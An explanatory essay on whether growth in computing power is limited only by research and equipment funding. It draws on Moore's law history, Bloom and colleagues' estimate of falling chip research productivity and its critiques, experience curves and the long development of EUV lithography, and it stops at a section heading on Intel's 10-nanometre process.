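# Whether computing progress is limited only by research and development funding

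## What does the claim that money is the only limit mean?

Computing hardware has been getting faster and cheaper for more than sixty years, and people have paid for every step of that progress. Chip companies pay for research that improves computing, and their customers pay for equipment that gives them more of it. Some people infer that money is the only real limit on computing power, which could then grow as fast and as far as anyone was willing to pay for. The question matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers have improved AI systems largely by giving them more computing power, so forecasters have to decide whether a big enough budget can always supply it.

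"Funding" can mean spending on chips or spending on research to improve them, and the two are easy to confuse. A company that orders another hundred thousand chips gets more computing power for itself, while one that hires more physicists to shrink the transistor gets nothing for years, and every buyer of chips gains if the work succeeds.

### Compute, prices and bottlenecks

Compute is the amount of calculation that someone has available or uses. People usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A thousand of them, running for two months at 30 per cent of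 full speed, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly the size of the training run (the computation that produces one AI model) behind DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model.

Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys. It can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's best AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the later chip performs 17 times as much computation per dollar.

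Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, published the first version of the law in 1965. Although the law doesn't cover speed or price, it became shorthand for computing progress in general because for decades smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power, as the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*. This shorthand has been less accurate since the early 2000s, when shrinking a transistor stopped making it both faster and more efficient.

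The claim that money is the only limit means that money is the binding constraint for everybody, all the time. A binding constraint is the limit holding growth back now, so relaxing any other limit changes nothing. An AI data centre, for example, needs chips, a building and electricity. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, electricity was the most common bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, and chip production became the bottleneck in 2026. While chips are the bottleneck, another power station adds no computing power.

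### Where the money goes

One piece of arithmetic keeps the different payments apart:

effective compute = spending on hardware × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much more a given amount of compute can do with today's methods than with those of a base year. In a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives the example of one FLOP on 2025 software doing the work of ten on 2020 software. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain.

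Suppose that in one year a developer doubles its spending, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as before, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Physical compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and effective compute, which also counts algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4. Over three such years, effective compute would grow about 590-fold, or about 74-fold if spending stayed constant. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, algorithms account for about half of the growth in effective compute, spending for a third, and cheaper computation for a sixth.

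The figures are illustrative but close to measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of 1.3. Doubling is a modest assumption for spending, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The factor for algorithms is the least certain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about three by dividing the fall in the price of running openly available models by the fall in hardware prices, though the cost of running a model is not quite the same as the cost of training one.

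Spending on equipment increases the spending factor. Spending on research increases computation per dollar, through better chips, and algorithmic efficiency, through better methods. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models hardware and software as improving in response to research spending rather than at a fixed yearly rate.

The division is only a first approximation, because the factors interact. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute that researchers use for experiments, so spending on equipment also improves algorithmic efficiency. (It leaves out research labour, partly for simplicity.) *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from improvements that save little compute in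 small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then be a result of bigger budgets.

Higher spending can also raise prices without adding compute. Suppose all developers together double their spending in a year when the chip factories cannot make any more chips. Sellers raise their prices until each dollar buys half as much. The identity still holds, but since 2 × 0.5 = 1, the world has no more compute than before. Something similar happened in 2026, when, according to CNAS, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing normally gets cheaper with age.

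### Three claims under one name

People who say that money is the only limit could mean any of these:

(a) More research funding always brings proportionately faster progress.

(b) Anyone with enough money can have as much compute as they want.

(c) Economics will stop progress before physics does.

Claim (a) is testable because it says that progress rises "proportionately" with research money. If research spending doubles, after allowing for researchers' rising wages, the yearly percentage improvement should double too. A long period in which spending multiplied while the pace of improvement stayed level would refute this claim, but not the much weaker claim that more research money brings some extra progress. Moore hinted at this problem in an interview with Gibbs (1997), *Gordon E. Moore*, when he said that advances engineers had once made fairly casually now took teams of PhDs, which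 is roughly how falling research productivity looks from inside a company.

Claim (b) is about money for equipment. It is false if a buyer cannot get chips, or the electricity to run them, at any price. For years AI companies got more chips by outbidding phone makers for factory time, but outbidding cannot get more chips for all buyers combined. CNAS found that, in 2026, long-term contracts had locked up so much production that additional capacity was unavailable at any price. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI chips. If that is right, (b) was false in 2026 even for some of the richest customers in the world.

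Claim (c) differs from the other two, which treat money as sufficient. Under (c), engineers will know how to make the next generation of chips, but money will run short because nobody will find it worth paying for. Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, has argued for this claim. A physical barrier that stopped the engineers while customers were still willing to pay for a way past it would refute (c). Anyone who rejects (a) has some reason to accept (c), since research that keeps getting harder will at some point cost more than it earns, perhaps well before the size of atoms becomes a limit. Moore's own remarks moved toward (c). In 1997 he saw no shortage of capital for factories costing $2.5 billion, but *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes capital costs rising faster than the industry's revenue.

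### How the claim can become empty

A defender of (b) can explain almost any shortage by saying that someone spent too little. If no chips are for sale, the defender can say that the buyer offered too little, or, if the factories are full, that somebody should have paid for more of them. This argument is partly right about the 2026 shortage. TSMC and the big makers of memory chips invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS, and this caution limited what the industry could produce in 2026. More investment in 2023 would have meant more chips three years later.

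Spending in 2023 might have prevented a shortage in 2026, but nobody in 2026 can go back and spend that money. If every shortage counts as a high price or a failure to spend earlier, no observation could count against the claim, so it is useless for forecasting.

To be worth debating, the claim that money is the only limit on compute must mean that more money would bring more compute within the period the forecast covers. Whether that is true depends on how much compute the buyer wants and how soon. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, meaning the delay between deciding to build something and having it in use, at different scales of investment. A developer with less than $30 million in compute can rent chips almost at once. At about $3 billion, it needs a new data centre and waits one to two years. At about $300 billion, it needs a new chip factory and waits four to five years. So money may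 well be the only limit for a start-up planning next month's experiment. It is not the only limit for someone who wants $300 billion worth of compute within two years, though it might be over ten years. These estimates are rough and have large exceptions. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

No standard text sets out the strongest position, that (a) and (b) both hold without limit. It is better understood as an assumption that people can make without noticing when they extend a trend. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that if this growth continues until 2030, it would allow training runs some 3,000 times larger. Anyone who cites that figure without the condition is assuming that chips, electricity and finance will all keep up, or that enough money will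 secure the chips and electricity.

Forecasters who discuss limits directly tend to be more careful. CSET's *AI and Compute* named training costs, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating many processors as limits. *Slowdown After 2028* comes closer to a money-only view. It projects that compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, mostly because of rising funding, but it does not expect funding to keep rising. Once funding levels off, compute grows 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years.

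### Did people make Moore's law come true?

One real argument for the money-only view from the history of computing is that Moore's law held because people decided to make it hold. Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who popularised the law's name, made this argument to Courtland in *Q&A*, an interview for the law's fiftieth anniversary. Mead used to explain that the law describes how humans behave and is not a law of physics. He said that better chips take an enormous creative effort by a great many clever people, who will make that effort only if they believe it will succeed, so their belief causes the result.

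Moore partly agreed. "In one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy," he told Gibbs, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the work. He later said that the industry had been introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, but that once companies recognised the pattern, they moved to every two years to get ahead of one another. If belief and effort set the pace, then money has a large influence on it, because money buys effort.

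Both men also said things that weaken the inference. Mead acknowledged to Courtland that the progress had to be physically possible. Around 1970 he and a student had calculated that transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the size that anyone had thought possible. Silicon turned out to leave a surprising amount of room for shrinking, so the belief in smaller transistors could come true. Moore told Fortune (2002) that the law had not driven Intel in its early years and that the company had begun to push the pace deliberately only in the last few generations of technology. The law could not have been self-fulfilling while nobody was following it, so something else kept the industry on the curve at first.

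It is also doubtful that there was a single prophecy to fulfil. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, after a transition of about five years. By his account, the slowdown came at once because the new kind of memory chip that was supposed to delay it failed. Moore denied ever giving the popular figure of eighteen months. Early progress was also less smooth than his 1975 graph suggests. The graph omits chips from 1965 to 1968, when few products came near the limit of what factories could make, and including them would have put a dip in the line. Progress was steadiest from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, when the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months. The prediction's long run of success is partly due to people adjusting it to fit each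 new period, so it is weak evidence that belief, or the money behind it, can sustain whatever pace an industry chooses.

Competition explains a good part of the steady stretch. Japan's government and its five largest electronics companies paid for a joint research programme in the late 1970s, and Japanese firms then beat most of their American rivals to the next generation of memory chips by almost two years. Earlier, a delay at the American firms would have held up that generation for everyone. Money clearly helped keep the industry on schedule, but it was less useful for getting ahead of schedule. The American firms were late because they had tried to build these chips with techniques meant for the generation after them.

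## How much faster do chips improve when research spending rises?

Keeping chips improving at the same rate became steadily more expensive. The standard estimate of this increase comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the growth of chip research with the growth in chip density, the number of transistors on a processor. Density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start.

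If Bloom and colleagues are right, claim (a), that more research funding always brings proportionately faster progress, is doubtful for chips, the best-known case in computing. Many economic models of growth contain a version of (a). They assume that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by a fixed percentage every year forever, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption on chips, crops, medicine and company accounts, and published the final version of their paper in the American Economic Review in 2020.

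### Counting the research

For chips, the economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. These include Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the research in 1971, so counting only today's famous companies would miss most of the early research and exaggerate the growth. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research on many other things, so the economists used the semiconductor share of each one's patents to estimate how much of its research budget to count.

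They then divided the total by a wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, research effort, is the number of researchers the money could have hired. If the budget and salaries both double, effort stays the same. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make effort appear to grow even if the number of researchers stayed the same, because salaries rise faster than prices as a country gets richer. Research would then look less productive every year even if it wasn't. Dividing by wages also roughly adjusts for talent, because if companies expand by hiring less able people at lower pay, those people add less to the total.

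Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year. With continuous compounding, that means doubling every two years, or growing 41 per cent from one year-end to the next. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. Since growth held steady while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors would have been doubling about every forty days.

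The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. The last column of the table below is calculated from the rise in effort and the roughly 21 doublings of density over the period.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve | Doublings of density per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 | 5.2 |
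| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| Narrow, less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Broad, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The narrow count applies the patent adjustment to every company, including chip specialists. The adjustment makes a big difference at Intel, where semiconductors fell from 75 per cent of patents in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. Effort still rises eightfold in this count, which is the most favourable to the money-only view. The rows with less weight on conglomerates also halve the weight of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions, since much of their work may have had little to do with processors. The dramatic Intel figures mostly reflect a start-up growing into a very large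 company. In 1971 Intel could build on research that much larger companies had paid for.

The estimate may understate the fall in research productivity. Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget, so chip research looks more productive than it is. Transistor counts also overstate progress after the early 2000s, when shrinking transistors began to bring fewer benefits. If the estimate leaves out some research from the early years, however, it overstates the fall.

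### What a doubling of effort buys

Bloom and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which progress makes further progress harder. With an allowance for duplicated work, the model is

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of chip density, S is research effort, A is chip density itself, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research effort goes to waste when laboratories duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, nothing goes to waste, and doubling research effort doubles the growth rate at any given density. If λ is 3/4, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68 per cent.

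The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, density doesn't affect the growth that a given effort produces, and with λ at 1 the model is the same as claim (a). If β is 0.2, every doubling of density cuts that growth by 13 per cent.

Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate n. The term S^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. Growth in density stays constant only if the two cancel, so that λn = βg, which gives

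g = λn/β

The long-run rate of chip improvement therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. If a research budget stops growing, even a large one cannot keep chips improving by the same percentage each year.

From 1971 to 2014, effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and density by 35 per cent, so λ/β is about 35/6.8, or roughly 5. Effort doubled every ten years, and density doubled about five times in the same period. These growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2, and research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. If λ is 3/4, β is about 0.15, and productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists have not agreed on a better value and partly because the wage adjustment already allows for weaker recruits. They add that duplication is probably worse when an industry tries to double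 its research in a single year than when it expands gradually.

Five doublings for each doubling of research is a very good return, which makes chips one of the strongest examples of what research money can do. By the same method, β is 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so doubling the country's research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 23 per cent. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it did so because demand for better chips kept growing.

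Two changes in funding show how the model works. In both, λ is 1, growth starts at 35 per cent, and effort has been growing at 6.8 per cent a year.

In the first case, effort stops growing, so the industry keeps the same number of researchers from then on. After t years the growth rate is

g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

With a frozen workforce, the growth rate of chip density falls to 0.35/1.68, or about 21 per cent a year, after ten years, so density takes 3.3 years to double instead of two. Growth keeps slowing after that, but it never stops. A frozen budget would slow progress more, because it would pay for fewer researchers as salaries rose. If salaries rose by 4 per cent a year, growth would fall to about 15 per cent after ten years.

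In the second case, the industry doubles its effort overnight and then lets it grow by 6.8 per cent a year as before. Growth jumps to 70 per cent, so for a moment claim (a) is exactly right. But faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, and growth drifts back towards 35 per cent:

g(t) = 0.35 / (1 − 0.5e^(−0.068t))

| Years after the change | Growth if effort stops growing | Density compared with the old path | Growth if effort doubles once | Density compared with the old path |
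|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.8 times | 54% | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 21% | 0.4 times | 47% | 8 times |
| 20 | 15% | 0.08 times | 40% | 17 times |

In the long run, the one-time doubling of research effort leaves density about 35 times higher than it would have been. This puts the industry ten years ahead of its old schedule, the same time effort would have taken to double anyway. The industry gains this lead only once, and gradually (after ten years it is about six years ahead), but it pays for twice as much research for ever. If duplicated work puts λ at 3/4, growth jumps only to 59 per cent and the lead builds more slowly, but its final size is the same because it depends on the ratio λ/β.

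Research effort would have to grow by 13.6 per cent a year to keep growth at 70 per cent permanently. From 1971 to 2014, it would have had to rise more than 300-fold, instead of the actual 18-fold.

The second case is less certain than the first. In the model, research improves chips immediately, whereas real chip research takes years, and money cannot remove all of the delay. The historical record also contains no sudden doubling of this kind. Companies treated Moore's law as a schedule, so their target pace partly determined their spending. The five-to-one ratio is good evidence of what it cost to stay on schedule, but weaker evidence of what an industry would get by spending far more than the schedule required. AI forecasting models that use this equation have the same weakness.

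### Percentages or transistors?

The best-known criticism of the estimate is about how it defines an idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues pointed out that Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as something that raises transistor density by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster with only 18 times as many researchers.

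The economist Brad DeLong had already made a similar point about an early draft, which put the rise in effort at 25-fold. In *Must-Read* (2017), he noted that after 25 doublings chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. He wasn't surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Later that year, in *Should-Read*, he accepted that progress was getting harder under the economists' definition but asked why that definition should be the benchmark.

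Both descriptions fit the same curve. Multiplying both sides of the model by A gives the number of transistors added each year:

transistors added per year = α S^λ A^(1−β)

With β at 0.2, the exponent on A is 0.8. As chips became denser, a given research effort therefore added far more transistors but raised the count by a smaller percentage. An exponent of 1 would have kept the percentage growth constant, and an exponent of 0 would have kept the number of transistors added each year constant.

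For questions about funding, percentage growth is the more useful measure, because forecasters multiply yearly growth factors and want to know what it would take to sustain them. Guzey and colleagues accept in an appendix that whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. Their objection about definitions is stronger against the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved but crop yields in percentages, although life expectancy and crop yields have both grown roughly linearly. Transistor counts are the only measured quantity in the paper that grew exponentially.

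Guzey and colleagues also try to show that the 18-fold figure is fragile. They start with the narrow count, which lowers the figure to 8. Then they suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research concerned solar cells, sensors and other products, which lowers it to 4. Next they suppose that the most gifted engineers moved into software, so that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability. From a long-running study of mathematically gifted young people, they infer that this drop would cut ideas per person to a quarter, which eliminates the remaining increase. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made research twice as hard, which would mean that chip ideas are twice as easy to find as in 1971.

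They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the research needed for each doubling of density stayed constant. Counting research more narrowly is a valid correction, and some allowance for solar cells and sensors seems fair, although the factor of two is a guess. If useful effort rose only fourfold, density doubled almost eleven times for each doubling of effort, and research money was about twice as effective as the baseline suggests.

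The steps about talent and bureaucracy offer other reasons why spending on chips achieved less, without removing any of that spending. A company that pays less gifted people to work in a slow organisation still gets less for its money. The wage adjustment should account for some of the loss of talent, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks ability closely enough. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as a Hewlett-Packard engineer in 1976, when the average male graduate earned $20,516.

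The effect of a surge in research depends on why research productivity fell. Suppose it fell by 6.8 per cent a year only because companies were ageing and talent was leaving, and not because of past progress. Doubling research effort once, and then letting it grow as before, would lift growth to 70 per cent and keep it there. Claim (a) would then be true, and the flat trend since 1971 would show only that something else was holding research back. If accumulated progress is the cause, growth would drift back to 35 per cent after the doubling. We cannot tell which explanation is right from a single pair of trends in effort and density. Some outside evidence points to accumulated progress. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams, as one would expect if they had more to learn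 before they could add anything new.

In a reply printed in the critique, Bloom and colleagues say they study exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. They argue that straight-line progress in other fields strengthens their case, because if linear growth already needs exponentially rising research, exponential growth must be harder still. They also ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The reply convincingly defends the direction of the change, which Guzey and colleagues don't dispute, but it doesn't defend the number 18.

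The dispute therefore leaves much of the funding question unchanged. Chip research effort rose several-fold while the percentage pace stayed level, which a version of (a) in which only money matters cannot explain. Few economists now defend such a version. Paul Romer, whose 1990 growth model assumes the proportional relationship, said in a 2018 interview that the model predicted much too fast an acceleration and that something must offset the rising number of researchers. The much weaker claim that more research money brings some extra progress also still holds, since density grows much faster than effort in every version of the estimate.

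The exact ratio of effort to progress is still uncertain, as is the reason it has changed. The estimate of β also covers only transistor chips, so it is a poor guide to what research on a replacement for them would achieve. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist who had measured progress in mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would not have foreseen the transistor.

### Is growth getting harder, or ideas?

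More recent studies examine whether research productivity has fallen at all in the wider economy. Economists usually measure it there with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Guzey and colleagues object that this statistic fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. A statistic that can fall during such a period measures ideas very indirectly at best.

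Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to avoid the problem by counting patents. They linked American patents to census records of private companies from 1977 onwards. Their data show the familiar pattern, in which research spending roughly tripled without a matching rise in the growth of sales per worker. They then looked separately at the step from research to patents and the step from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, and firms with more patent growth continued to have more growth in sales per worker. The growth that patents could not explain weakened, especially after 2002. Changes in regulation or competition might be responsible, or firms might be benefiting less from each other's ideas. A related essay in Asterisk suggests that ideas have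 become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since companies keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth little. Fort and colleagues therefore also count citations and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones. Both measures were also higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Companies listed on the stock market, however, ended the period with fewer ordinary patents per research dollar than they started with.

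Even in these optimistic results, a firm's patents rose much less than proportionally with its research spending. A 10 per cent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and a little under 5 per cent more by the mid-2010s. At the later rate, doubling a firm's budget was associated with only about 40 per cent more patents. These correlations within single firms are not estimates of λ, which describes the whole industry, because one firm's extra spending might help its rivals or duplicate their work.

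Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues choose whatever value of β makes the equation fit, with a different one for each industry, so no data could prove the equation wrong. This is a fair objection to the chip estimate too, and both worked cases depend on the fitted value. The patent evidence does less to undermine the chip estimate. Transistor density is a direct measure of technical progress, not an estimate based on sales, so weak competition or heavy regulation downstream would not show up in it. Fort and colleagues also find that breakthrough patents surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back, which they accept is consistent with diminishing returns within a technology as it matures. New fields can keep up the supply of ideas across an economy while progress in each older field, including the shrinking of transistors, gets harder.

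Companies keep raising their research budgets, which is puzzling if research is becoming so much less productive. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) examined American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research had roughly doubled since the 1970s. It also found signs that research was going out of date faster, because rivals were replacing each other's products more quickly. A company can therefore earn more from research even though its lead over competitors doesn't last as long.

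Companies can earn higher returns on research even while progress per researcher slows. If a chip designer's new product takes sales from a rival, the designer counts the whole gain as a return on its research, although part of that gain is the rival's loss. Each percentage point of chip density can therefore cost the industry more than the last one did, while every company still has good reason to fund research.

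## Can money shorten the time that chip research takes?

The model Bloom and colleagues fitted leaves out the years that chip research takes. A chip company with a rival close behind would often pay a great deal to get its results sooner. Money can speed up the research to some extent, by letting the company divide the work among more people or try several approaches at once, but parts of the work are hard to speed up.

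Some steps in chip research must happen in order. Nobody can test a light-sensitive coating for a new kind of light until somebody has built a lamp that makes that light, and factory workers cannot learn to use a machine that doesn't exist yet. If such steps take up six years of a ten-year project, the project still takes six years even with enough money to finish everything else instantly. A rich company can start a later step early by guessing how the earlier one will turn out, but it wastes the work if the guess is wrong.

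Engineers also pick up know-how that nobody has written down. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives the example of telling whether a flaw in a silicon wafer came from the machine that printed the circuit or from some other step. People learn this on real machines, usually beside someone who already knows how. A company can hire experienced people from a rival, but that mostly moves existing know-how between companies.

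Finally, products get better and cheaper as companies make more of them, because higher output reveals rare faults and gives workers practice. Money ought to help more here, since it can pay for that output.

### The experience curve

The experience curve is the rule that the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936, so it also goes by the name of Wright's law. As a formula,

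cost of the next unit = B x^(−w)

where x is cumulative output, B is a constant and w sets the speed of learning. If w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

Suppose the cost of making a unit falls by 20% each time a company doubles the total number it has made. If the next unit costs $100 after the first 1,000, it costs about $51 after 8,000. A company that makes 1,000 a year needs seven years to get from 1,000 to 8,000, while one that makes 7,000 a year needs only one. If the added production is what causes the cost to fall, a buyer or a government can reach the lower cost six years sooner by paying for the extra output.

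The rival rule, which generalizes Moore's law to any technology, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much manufacturers produce. If it is right, the extra output does not make cost fall any sooner.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the two rules and four others on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and memory chips. For each technology, they fitted each rule to the data up to a given year and measured its error in forecasting later costs. Wright's law forecast best, but the rule based on time alone was close behind, and the difference over long periods was only borderline statistically significant. A rule based on each year's output did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the size of the factory.

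The two rules did about equally well because output in almost every industry had grown at a steady rate. Suppose cumulative output doubles every two years while cost falls by 20 per cent every two years. "Twenty per cent per doubling" and "twenty per cent per two years" then give identical forecasts. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative output grows at a rate g, the data will fit an experience curve with exponent w = m/g, even if output has no influence on cost. In this example, m is about 0.112 a year and g about 0.347, so w is about 0.32. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely across their data.

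The two rules make different predictions only when output departs from its trend. If output suddenly speeds up, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while the time-only rule predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. The 62 technologies had too few such breaks to show which rule is right. Even a break would need careful interpretation, because falling costs can also raise output, since cheaper products sell better.

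Some more direct evidence for chips comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), in which the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared makers of memory chips. They estimated that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a competitor made. This fits the idea that much of the know-how stays with the people who did the work.

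### Thirty years of extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer, a process called lithography. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with wavelengths down to 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To make the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines.

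The first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, 33 years after the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita showed early EUV images to a sceptical audience. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) describes the funding during those years. Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding the work at its laboratories a few years later, Intel and its partners committed another $250 million. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

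The dates kept slipping. Intel's consortium wanted a machine on the factory floor in 2004, but ASML didn't ship prototypes until 2006, followed by a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production model in 2013. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had predicted volume production for 2006. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) recounts that Benschop held up a Samsung phone at a workshop in 2019 and admitted that his prediction was off by 13 years.

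According to Bits&Chips' *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, the weak light source was by far the main reason that chipmakers didn't start using EUV around 2010. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, and below that speed the machines cost too much to use. Chipmakers also had to adapt masks, coatings and design software to the new machines, and each change affected the others. Hofman reports that this took them one or two generations of chip technology after the machine's launch.

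In 2012 ASML's three biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to put about €5.2 billion into the company. Only €1.38 billion of this was for research, spread over five years, or about €276 million a year. The other €3.85 billion bought 23 per cent of ASML's shares, and ASML (2012) announced that it would return all of that cash to its other shareholders. According to Semiconductor Digest, Intel's €829 million share of the research money also had to cover a separate project on larger wafers, though Intel promised advance orders for machines too.

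ASML's engineers still needed about five years to make the light source powerful enough for industrial use. Nobody knows how long they would have needed without the deal. VerWey describes ASML as short of cash at the time, and its competitors had already dropped out as costs rose, Canon in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. The customers' money, and perhaps even more their promise to buy, probably did more to ensure that EUV arrived at all than to make it arrive sooner.

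The history also offers some evidence that money can shorten research, because part of EUV's delay was a choice. Engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with DUV, so EUV became less urgent in the early 2000s, and the team ASML assigned to a prototype in 2001 was small and had modest resources. A better-funded programme might have run into the light-source problem several years earlier.

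The machines improved quickly once factories began using them heavily. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) reports that they processed 2.5 million wafers from January 2018 to late 2019, more than in the previous seven years together. The share of time they were able to run rose substantially in 2018, and ASML redesigned the source so that technicians could replace its main mirror in under eight hours. Light sources have since reached 600 watts in industrial use, and *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a successful demonstration at 1,000 watts. This looks like learning from volume, but ASML's engineers also had more time and more revenue in those years, so the effect of volume is hard to isolate. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty in their study of 62 technologies.

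### Intel's 10-nanometre process

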